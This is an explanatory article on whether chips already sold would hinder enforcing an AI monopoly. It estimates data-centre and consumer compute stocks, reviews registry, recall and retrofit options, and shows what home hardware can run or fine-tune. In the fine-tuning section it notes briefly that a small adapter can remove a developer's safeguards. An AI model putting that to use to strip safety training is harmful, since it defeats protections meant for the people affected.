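# Existing chips and consumer hardware as an obstacle to enforcing an AI monopoly

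## Why would control of new chip production leave a problem behind?

An AI monopoly is an arrangement in which one state, coalition or company leads in artificial intelligence and stops everyone else from building rival systems. None exists, but writers on AI policy have worked out in some detail how an authority might restrict who builds advanced AI, and most of them begin with the specialised chips that AI runs on. A few firms make those chips, so a government with enough leverage over the firms could decide who receives new ones. That leverage would not give it control over the chips customers already own. This installed base ranges from server processors at roughly $30,000 each to gaming graphics cards, consoles and phones, and it keeps working regardless of who controls new production.

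### Compute, memory and three kinds of work

Compute is the computing power available for AI, or the amount of calculation a task uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The largest training run in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip introduced in 2022, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that rate, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4, which is why developers link tens of thousands of chips together.

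Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, says in its *Summary* of a draft treaty that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

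Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. The imperfection matters for consumer hardware because the figure measures only arithmetic, and a chip also needs enough memory to hold the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 70 gigabytes for the parameters alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and most gaming cards have far less. Their owners must compress the model, split it across several cards or put up with slow transfers from ordinary memory. If they split it, the cards spend time passing intermediate results to one another.

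How much existing chips matter depends on what they are used for. Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters over a vast body of data, and it takes more compute than any other step in development. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model and typically takes much less. Inference is running the model to get answers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a frontier model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, although serving millions of users takes so many copies that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. Hardware that can't train a frontier model may therefore still run or modify one that somebody else trained. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

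### Why chips are the usual point of control

The monopolist could be a state, a group of states or a company. The United States is the obvious candidate among states. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone there, and about 10% to China. Five large American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But a company has no police or customs service, so it would need a government's backing to control hardware owned by others.

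To anyone trying to enforce an AI monopoly, chips would look like the best thing to control. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. Large AI installations are easy to detect, since a machine with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage and cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and read off their specifications. And very few firms can make them. Algorithms and trained models lack most of these properties, because they can be copied for free and the original stays in place. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

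Chip production is highly concentrated. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of advanced fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and TSMC also controls nearly all of the packaging that joins the two. If tracking the output of these plants proved too hard, an authority could close them. The treaty notes published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback. According to the notes, factories deserve stricter treatment than chips because a chip stays useful for a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many.

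This case is weaker once the chips have left the plant. Concentration describes the makers and detectability describes large installations, so neither applies to a single card in a spare room. Excludability also starts to work against the monopolist, because after the sale the owner can withhold the chip from the monopolist, just as the monopolist could withhold it from buyers before.

Whether control of new production reaches consumer hardware also depends on which factories it covers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. Much of the rest of those logic chips go into phones and PCs. A monopolist who restricted packaging and high-bandwidth memory would reduce the supply of AI accelerators with little damage to other industries, but gaming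 cards and phones would still be produced, since they generally need neither. Stopping consumer hardware as well would mean rationing the chips in nearly every modern device.

### Flow and stock

Control of production acts on a flow, and what rivals can do depends on a stock. The relation between them is simple:

**next year's stock = this year's stock − attrition + new sales**

Suppose the world begins a year with 100 units of AI compute. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that total compute capacity was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, which would mean sales of about 160 units. If attrition (chips failing, being scrapped or losing support) removes 10 units, the year ends with 250. If every chip factory had closed on the first day, it would have ended with 90. Closing the factories would greatly reduce future compute, but it would barely affect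 what people could do with the machines they already have.

Once sales stop, the stock shrinks only through attrition. If attrition is 10% a year, 59 of the original 100 units remain after five years and 35 after ten. If it is 25% a year, 24 remain after five years and 6 after ten. These rates are illustrative, and the real ones are disputed, but the problem would last a few years at the higher rate and a generation at the lower one.

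Old chips can remain dangerous even when they are a small share of the world's computing power. While production is growing, that share shrinks quickly. The computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, the last two years' shipments make up most of the total, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count because they barely change it. But a cluster big enough to train a dangerous model is no less dangerous after someone else builds a bigger one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore reject the objection that monitoring new chips is enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty mentioned above, they write that risk "derives from the absolute number of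 unmonitored chips", whatever share of the world total those chips make up.

Timing adds to the difficulty. At the current pace, a monopolist who waits one more year before taking hold of production faces a leftover stock about 2.6 times as large. Buyers who see a restriction coming also hoard. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of high-bandwidth memory that Epoch AI could not attribute to the four big designers rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of American export controls. (A residual of that kind can also contain modelling error.)

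Still, production control makes the stock finite. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from misuse, bringing new chips under control, and finding undeclared existing chips. They judge that controlling new chips is technically solvable today, in the worst case by halting production. Once that is done, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start, because no new chips can join the hidden stock. Yet they also expect that search to be the first of the three jobs to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation falls. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, as do the Epoch AI figures above, which put sales at an estimated 20 million or so H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Both leave out consumer hardware, which is a separate stock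 with its own sales and attrition.

### What the monopolist is trying to achieve

Whether leftover chips matter depends on the aim, and "monopoly" can cover at least three.

The mildest aim is to stay ahead. A monopolist with this aim can tolerate a great deal of old hardware, because only the ratio of its compute to everyone else's matters, and that ratio grows as it adds chips and its rivals cannot. If the monopolist and its rivals started level, the rivals received no new chips and the monopolist's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have more than 17 times their compute after three years, even if none of their chips failed. American export controls since October 2022 have roughly this aim. They deny Chinese buyers the best data-centre chips to slow a competitor, but they contain exceptions for consumer-grade chips and do nothing about hardware delivered earlier.

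Preventing any rival frontier system is a harder aim, because a rival can be far behind in total compute and still have enough to build one. The relevant quantity is the most compute that one actor could gather and use together. On this view, a million graphics cards are tolerable in gaming PCs across a million homes but may not be in a single warehouse. Scher and colleagues take this approach in their draft rules, which cap any cluster outside a monitored site at 16 H100-equivalents. The tolerable amount also shrinks as algorithms improve, because a smaller cluster can then do the same work.

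The most demanding aim is to prevent every dangerous use of AI, including uses of models that already exist. This requires controlling fine-tuning and inference, which can run on quite small machines. Sastry and colleagues point out that individual copies of a model need so little compute that finding the computers they run on is extremely difficult, and that some harms, such as the design of a new pathogen, do not grow with the scale of use. Scher and colleagues want a halt before dangerous models exist partly because governments would afterwards have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. This aim depends as much on guarding models as on counting chips, because old graphics cards would be much less of a worry if the parameters of dangerous models were kept secure. If those parameters were in circulation, the amount of leftover hardware that could be tolerated would fall towards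 zero.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that stockpiles of uncontrolled chips threaten a scheme meant to uphold norms worldwide, but not one meant to restrain particular actors on particular machines. They add that most real policy goals need at least some assurance about everyone.

### Four possible responses

A monopolist facing the installed base has four broad options, which it could combine.

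- It could inventory the hardware, building a chip registry that records which chips exist, who holds them and where they are.
- It could recall chips, by purchase or by order, or consolidate them, which means moving them into declared and monitored sites whether or not the owner changes.
- It could disable or limit them through a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in the chip or its firmware that reports or restricts use, and that older chips would have to receive as a retrofit.
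- It could ignore some or all of them and accept whatever risk remains.

Aarne and Petrie, writing for the British research agency ARIA, discuss a census of data-centre chips, a recall of some of them, a retrofit with security hardware that can enforce rules on the chip, and a probable exemption for consumer GPUs.

The detailed plans for controlling existing chips come mostly from people who write about treaties and export controls, and none of them advocates a monopoly. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, all of them for international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the longest list of tools, including a requirement that chip owners register their hardware with a central regulator. Such tools depend on consent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control through the declarations that states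 make on joining an agreement, and the coalition that Scher and colleagues imagine accepts the same limits it puts on others. A monopolist would be asking its rivals to give up computing capacity while keeping its own, and could expect few honest declarations. The plans are also least detailed on consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it for later research, Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt it, and Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale computing from such controls entirely.

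## How much capable hardware exists, and who holds it?

The most useful counts come from Epoch AI, which estimates the computing power of data-centre accelerators, and Jon Peddie Research, an American market-research firm, which counts the number of graphics processors shipped for PCs, regardless of speed. Neither tracks consoles or phones, and neither adds the two stocks together. Accelerators are much better documented than PC graphics processors because few companies make them and most of them publish accounts.

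### Data-centre accelerators

Chip designers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from financial data. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the AI processor revenue that the company reports every quarter. It splits that revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold. It then converts these numbers into H100-equivalents.

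Between February 2024 and January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from this business. About 80% came from the H100 and the closely related H200, at an average price of around $28,000, which gives a rough estimate of 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which use a finer breakdown, add up to about 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

Prices are the least certain input to Epoch AI's model, but its estimates can be checked against Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. The first estimate is higher than Huang's figure and the second is lower, so the model may be assigning some revenue to the wrong generation.

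There is less evidence for other companies. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs exist, so Epoch AI infers Google's spending from the accounts of Broadcom, which handles TPU production. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei and is least sure about Amazon. Most of its estimates have a 90% range that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Epoch AI counts an A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, as 0.32 H100-equivalents and AMD's MI300X as 1.3. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to sell legally in China, counts as only 0.15. But an H20 has more memory than an H100, so it is more useful for running a large model than 0.15 of an H100.

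The totals have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, since buyers need a quarter or two to install them.

That figure only runs to the end of 2025. About 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, and the growth rate that Li found implies roughly 31 million by mid-2026. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom delivered about 800,000 TPUs in one quarter of 2026, adding computing capacity equal to a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, by the end of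 July.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. This count of physical chips happens to match the figure of 20 million H100-equivalents because many weak chips offset a smaller number of strong ones. Nvidia made about half of the chips, but its chips provide over 66% of the computing power. Compiling a chip registry would require finding the physical chips, but computing power matters more when the concern is a rival's training run.

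Epoch AI's Nvidia count begins in 2022, omits chips for self-driving cars, and treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre card, as zero. These omissions are probably small next to 20 million. Company accounts give a fair idea of how many accelerators exist, but public records show the locations of only a small share of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used public data to survey more than 500 large AI systems, captured only 10–20% of existing capacity.

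### Who owns the accelerators

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That was about 14 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 20 million. Google owned around 5 million and Meta about 2.3 million.

This concentration would help the United States a great deal if the United States were the monopolist, because five companies subject to US courts own most of the world's accelerators. For the same reason, it would hinder any other state that tried to enforce a monopoly.

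The remaining 29% comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI can put names to part of it:

- CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 852,000.
- xAI, now owned by SpaceX, had about 550,000.
- Tesla reported 120,000 in September 2025.
- Chinese owners had perhaps 2 million, including Huawei chips, legal purchases from Nvidia and smuggled ones.

Subtracting these leaves somewhat more than 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but it thinks smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the Nvidia chips among them. Some belong to "sovereign AI" projects, a marketing term for computing capacity that governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own. Such projects supplied 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. The main sources were Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United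 Kingdom.

Two million H100-equivalents spread across many holders is more than the roughly 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 for all of its research, training and customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud providers. A monopolist with authority over the cloud companies could therefore cut off a leading developer without seizing any chips. But the five AI developers with the most compute were using only around 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, less than half of what was running worldwide. The rental market holds millions of H100-equivalents that the leading developers don't use, and a newcomer could rent some of them.

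### Graphics cards in PCs

Jon Peddie Research publishes two series that are easy to confuse. The narrower one covers add-in boards, the separate graphics cards that go into desktop PCs. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports that 11.2 million shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and 44.8 million in all of 2025.

The wider series covers every graphics processor in a PC, including the modest ones built into the main processor. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, reports shipments of 72.8 million for the same three months. Many PCs have both a built-in and a separate graphics processor, so the count comes to 118 graphics processors for every 100 main processors. Peddie counts data-centre GPUs separately, at 3.75 million for the quarter, so PC graphics processors outnumbered them about nineteen to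 one.

These are also estimates. The two releases came out a week apart, but one reports a 4% fall in add-in boards from the previous quarter and the other reports a 9.9% fall.

The firm also gives two figures for the installed base, both forecasts. Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, expects 193 million add-in boards to be in use in 2030. GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q1’26 Market Watch report* reports the firm's forecast of 3 billion graphics processors of all kinds in 2029. Most of these will be weak integrated processors, since the firm expects only 12% of PCs to have a discrete GPU (a graphics processor on its own chip).

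The forecasts also seem to assume different lifespans. At the current rate of about 290 million a year, 3 billion processors equal ten years of shipments, while the 193 million boards equal only about four and a half years of board shipments. The narrower forecast may therefore assume that people replace graphics cards quickly, but a card often still works after it leaves its first PC. If cards work for eight years, and sales had been steady at 45 million a year, about 360 million working cards would exist, and those beyond the 193 million would be the oldest and slowest.

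These releases don't include a current count. Applying the same four and a half years to recent sales gives about 200 million boards, so the 2030 forecast is an acceptable estimate for today. It may be too high for 2030. The firm expected board sales to shrink by 2.5% a year when it made the forecast, but by November a memory shortage had raised prices and the firm was forecasting a decline of 9.1% a year to 2028.

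We know only roughly who holds these cards. Most are in private homes, and others are in offices, internet cafés and small rental businesses. Consumer and commercial hardware also overlap. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI infers from its power use that they were a mixture of data-centre chips and cards from RTX, Nvidia's gaming and workstation brand.

### Converting the cards into H100-equivalents

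Comparing the total computing power of gaming cards and accelerators requires the speed of each type of chip and the number in use. Nvidia publishes the speeds. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its "dense" speed, the measure Epoch AI uses. Advertisements often quote twice that figure, but the higher speed applies only when an AI model's numbers include many zeros in a regular pattern.

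The number of each model in use is harder to establish. The table assumes an illustrative mix for 190 million boards, with one Nvidia card representing each group. All speeds are for dense computation. The speed of the GTX 1060, which has no dedicated AI circuits, is calculated from its core count and clock rate.

| Card standing for the group | Assumed share | Boards (millions) | 8-bit speed (trillion/s) | H100-equivalents per card | Group total (millions) |
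|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 (2016) | 40% | 76 | 17.5 | 0.009 | 0.7 |
| RTX 3060 (2021) | 45% | 85.5 | 102 | 0.052 | 4.4 |
| RTX 4070 (2023) | 12% | 22.8 | 233 | 0.118 | 2.7 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 3% | 5.7 | 661 | 0.334 | 1.9 |
| All boards | 100% | 190 | | 0.051 | 9.7 |

With this mix, the world's desktop graphics cards add up to nearly 10 million H100-equivalents. The two faster groups make up 15% of the cards but provide almost half of that computing power, while the oldest 40% provide about 7%.

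The answer depends heavily on the average, which nobody knows well:

| Assumed average per board | Total for 190 million boards | Compared with accelerators sold by end of 2025 (20 million) | Compared with the mid-2026 estimate (31 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.8 million | 19% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 9.5 million | 48% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 19 million | 95% | 61% |

An average of 0.02 would mean most cards in use are old or were cheap when new. An average of 0.1 would mean the typical card is nearly as fast as an RTX 4070, which is hard to believe because owners take years to replace their cards. Something near 0.05 seems more likely, though a survey of the cards in use could raise or lower that estimate considerably.

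MIRI's rule of thumb is that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That would put the average at 0.1 to 0.33 of an H100 and the total at 19 million to 63 million H100 equivalents. Measured by 8-bit speed, the RTX 4070 and RTX 4090 fall within the 0.1 to 0.33 range, but the cards most people own fall below it.

Gaming cards may have rivalled the accelerator stock at the end of 2025, but they have since fallen behind, even on the highest of the three averages in the table. This is because the accelerator total more than doubles each year, while yearly sales of graphics cards are shrinking.

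### Laptops, consoles, shared-memory PCs and phones

Figures for the other layers are much poorer. Jon Peddie Research's releases give only indirect evidence of the number of gaming laptops. The forecast of three billion graphics processors, at 118 for every 100 main processors, implies about 2.5 billion PCs. If 12% of those have a discrete GPU, the total is 300 million, about 110 million more than the forecast for desktop boards. The difference should be mostly laptops. This estimate is weak because the two forecasts have different end years and may use different assumptions about how long hardware lasts. At 0.05 H100-equivalents each, 110 million laptops would add between 5 and 6 million H100-equivalents.

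Laptop chips are also slower than desktop cards with the same name. The laptop RTX 4090 has about half the rated speed of the desktop card, and 16 gigabytes of memory instead of 24.

Sony's consoles are easier to count, because the company had reported sales of more than 80 million PlayStation 5s by late 2025. Microsoft stopped publishing Xbox unit sales years ago, but it says the Xbox Series X can perform 49 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.025 H100-equivalents. If the PlayStation 5 were as fast, 80 million of them would come to 2 million H100-equivalents. Both consoles have 16 gigabytes of memory and run only software that the manufacturer has approved, so an owner would have to break or bypass that restriction before using one for AI.

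In some PCs, the main processor and the graphics processor share one large pool of memory. Apple's Macs work this way, as do some newer machines with AMD and Nvidia chips. Apple has sold its Mac Studio desktop with up to 512 gigabytes, more than six times the memory of an H100. Such a machine can hold an open-weight model too big for any gaming card, though it will run the model slowly. A scale based on arithmetic speed therefore ranks these PCs too low. It is unclear how many PCs with this much memory exist, because Apple no longer reports unit sales and most Macs have a small fraction of that memory.

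Phones are the most numerous type of hardware, with more than a billion sold each year. Apple rates the AI circuits of the iPhone 15 Pro, from 2023, at 35 trillion operations a second. A billion phones of that speed would add up to almost 18 million H100-equivalents, close to the total for all accelerators sold by the end of 2025, though no one could get anywhere near that much computing out of them.

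### Why a sum of peak speeds overstates usable power

A chip reaches its peak speed only when it has nothing to wait for and stays cool. Phones slow down within minutes because they have no fan. Even well-run data centres commonly get less than half of peak speed from their accelerators when training large models. Adding up the peak speeds of consumer hardware ignores several further losses.

The first constraint is memory. The typical card in the table, an RTX 3060, has 12 gigabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model would need six cards and leave only 2 gigabytes across all six for the calculation.

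The cards also have to exchange results. Inside a server, an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second. A home internet connection that uploads 20 megabits a second is about 360,000 times slower. How much work people can do over such links is a separate question.

The 190 million boards in the table would also draw about 31 gigawatts at their rated power, not counting the rest of each PC. That is more than four times as much power per H100-equivalent as an H100 uses, and the owners would have to pay for it. They also want their machines for other things. If each board were free for eight hours a day, the 9.7 million H100-equivalents would average about 3.2 million, before any of the other losses.

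For private use of a small model, however, the conversion undervalues ordinary gaming cards. When a model fits on a single card, its speed often depends on how fast the card can read its own memory. An RTX 3060 has only a twentieth of an H100's arithmetic speed, but it reads memory at about a ninth of the H100's rate.

Peak arithmetic speed is an imperfect measure of capability, even among accelerators. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its 8-bit computing power. Newer server chips have improved in memory and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic, and consumer cards are weakest in those links.

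The usable share of a consumer card's rated computing power depends a good deal on who holds the card. A company with 20,000 RTX 4090s in one building would have the rated computing power of about 6,700 H100s. It could run the cards all day and connect them with fast cables, though each would still have only 24 gigabytes of memory. The same cards spread across 20,000 homes would have the same rated total, but they would be idle or running games most of the time, and only household broadband would connect them.

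## What could someone do with the hardware already sold?

Running a finished model is the easiest use of an old chip, and training a large model from scratch is the hardest. Fine-tuning and running many copies of a model come in between. Each use strains a different part of the hardware.

### Running a model on one device

Memory is the first limit, because the device needs room for some working memory as well as the model's parameters. Developers have usually released models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Owners of small cards use versions that store each parameter less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Four bits, or half a byte, is a common choice. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the sums are:

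- at 16 bits, 30 billion × 2 bytes = 60 gigabytes
- at 4 bits, 30 billion × 0.5 bytes = 15 gigabytes

The working memory mostly holds a record of the conversation so far. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store numbers for each token so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text. If a model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, each token takes 64 × 2,048 × 2 = 262,144 bytes. A conversation of 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 English words) takes 8.4 gigabytes.

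| Precision | Parameters | Working memory for 32,000 tokens | Total | On a 32-gigabyte card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 60 GB | 8.4 GB | 68.4 GB | Does not fit |
| 8 bits | 30 GB | 8.4 GB | 38.4 GB | Does not fit |
| 4 bits | 15 GB | 8.4 GB | 23.4 GB | Fits, with 8.6 GB to spare |

Real files are somewhat larger than this arithmetic predicts, because quantised models usually keep their most sensitive parts at higher precision. A 27-billion-parameter model should need 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, but Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives about 17. A 35-billion-parameter model should need 17.5 gigabytes, but *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models at home, lists 20.5 to 24.7. Even with that much extra, a 30-billion-parameter model would still fit on the 32-gigabyte card.

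Once a model fits in memory, memory bandwidth usually limits its speed, because the chip has to read every parameter it uses each time it produces a token. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 1.8 terabytes a second, so a model that requires reading 15 gigabytes per token can produce at most 120 tokens a second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which requires reading about 40 gigabytes per token. An Apple laptop that reads 546 gigabytes a second could in theory produce 13 or 14 tokens a second with this model, but achieves 8 to 12 in practice.

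Many recent models avoid most of this reading because they have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. It needs nearly as much memory as any other model of its size but runs much faster.

Mark Bartlett's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* reports tests of this model on old cards by the hobbyist site InsiderLLM. An RTX 3090, a 24-gigabyte card from 2020, produced 127 tokens a second. A 12-gigabyte RTX 3060, with part of the model in the PC's ordinary memory, produced 34 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. The RTX 3060 represented the largest group of gaming cards in the estimate above.

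Quantisation makes models perform worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the typical loss from 4-bit storage at one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests on which the best laptop model then scored 47. The loss may feel larger in daily work. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes running local models in a small software business on an expensive workstation card. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still would not leave the models unsupervised, because they got stuck in loops and made things up. These faults were worst in versions compressed to fit a consumer card.

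### How far the models that fit trail the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open-weight models that fit on a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. A summary on Longterm Wiki breaks down Epoch AI's result by benchmark:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7 months |
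| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12 months |

Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In its data, for example, Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of the 54% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored six months earlier. On LMArena, however, users rated Phi-4 well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly below the GPT-4 of June 2023. LMArena, where a developer can't prepare a model for a fixed set of questions, also has the longest lag in the table.

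Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough update for 2026. The hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 145 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147 in April 2025, so the lag was about ten months, within the earlier range. This estimate is based on only one model, whose score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151.

Other evidence from 2026 points to a smaller gap on some tests. In August, Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) noted that this score put the 27-billion-parameter model within one point of two leading open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis has since replaced several of the index's tests with harder ones, so newer scores can't be compared with that 52. On the harder version, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*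 gives the same model a score of 20. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25, the highest of any model under 150 billion parameters.

When size isn't limited, the best open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found a similar gap on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched the score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider for some skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it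 at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Most people could not run these leading models at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it needs about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters alone would take the memory of 18 RTX 5090s or 46 RTX 3060s. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't solve this, because the next token may require any of the parameters, so they must all remain accessible.

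A single gaming card can run a very large model if the rest of the machine has enough memory. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes a company demonstration with a 748-billion-parameter model that takes up 510 gigabytes. The model produced 79 tokens a second in a filmed run and 43 a second across 18 shorter requests, but it took more than three minutes to begin answering a question about a very long document. The machine was a server, and the model occupied about 500 gigabytes of its ordinary memory, while most home PCs have 16 or 32. A monopolist who counted only graphics cards could not tell which machines can run a large model, because that also depends on how much ordinary memory each machine has.

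Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) uses the consumer lag to forecast that any capability that appears at the frontier will be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That forecast is for a world in which many companies train models and some publish the parameters. A successful monopolist would have stopped both. Small models also improve partly because developers train them on the output of larger ones, so they would improve more slowly if nobody outside the monopoly had a large new model whose output they could train on. The lag would then grow each year. The monopolist could not undo the release of models that people have already downloaded, which would run on existing cards for as long as the cards worked.

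### Fine-tuning a finished model

Fine-tuning every parameter takes far more memory than running the model. For each parameter, the computer has to store its value, how to adjust it, and running averages that steady the adjustments. With the most common method, this comes to about 16 bytes per parameter. A 30-billion-parameter model needs around 480 gigabytes, or fifteen 32-gigabyte cards, plus the memory used to process the training text.

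People with one card can fine-tune a model by freezing it and training a small add-on, called an adapter. An adapter with 150 million parameters needs about 2.4 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen model takes 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so the total is about 17.4 gigabytes, which leaves almost half of a 32-gigabyte card for processing the training text. Free software handles the details. Unsloth, for instance, offers a desktop program that runs and trains Qwen4.

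Speed is seldom a problem for jobs of this size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of examples would therefore take 6 × 30 billion × 10 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A card that sustained 5 × 10¹³ operations a second would finish in ten hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is among the strictest proposals, would ban fine-tuning only above 10²³ FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much.

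An adapter can teach a model a format, a style or a narrow skill, and it can remove a developer's safeguards. It is much worse at adding large amounts of knowledge or making a weak model reason like a strong one. To improve reasoning, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

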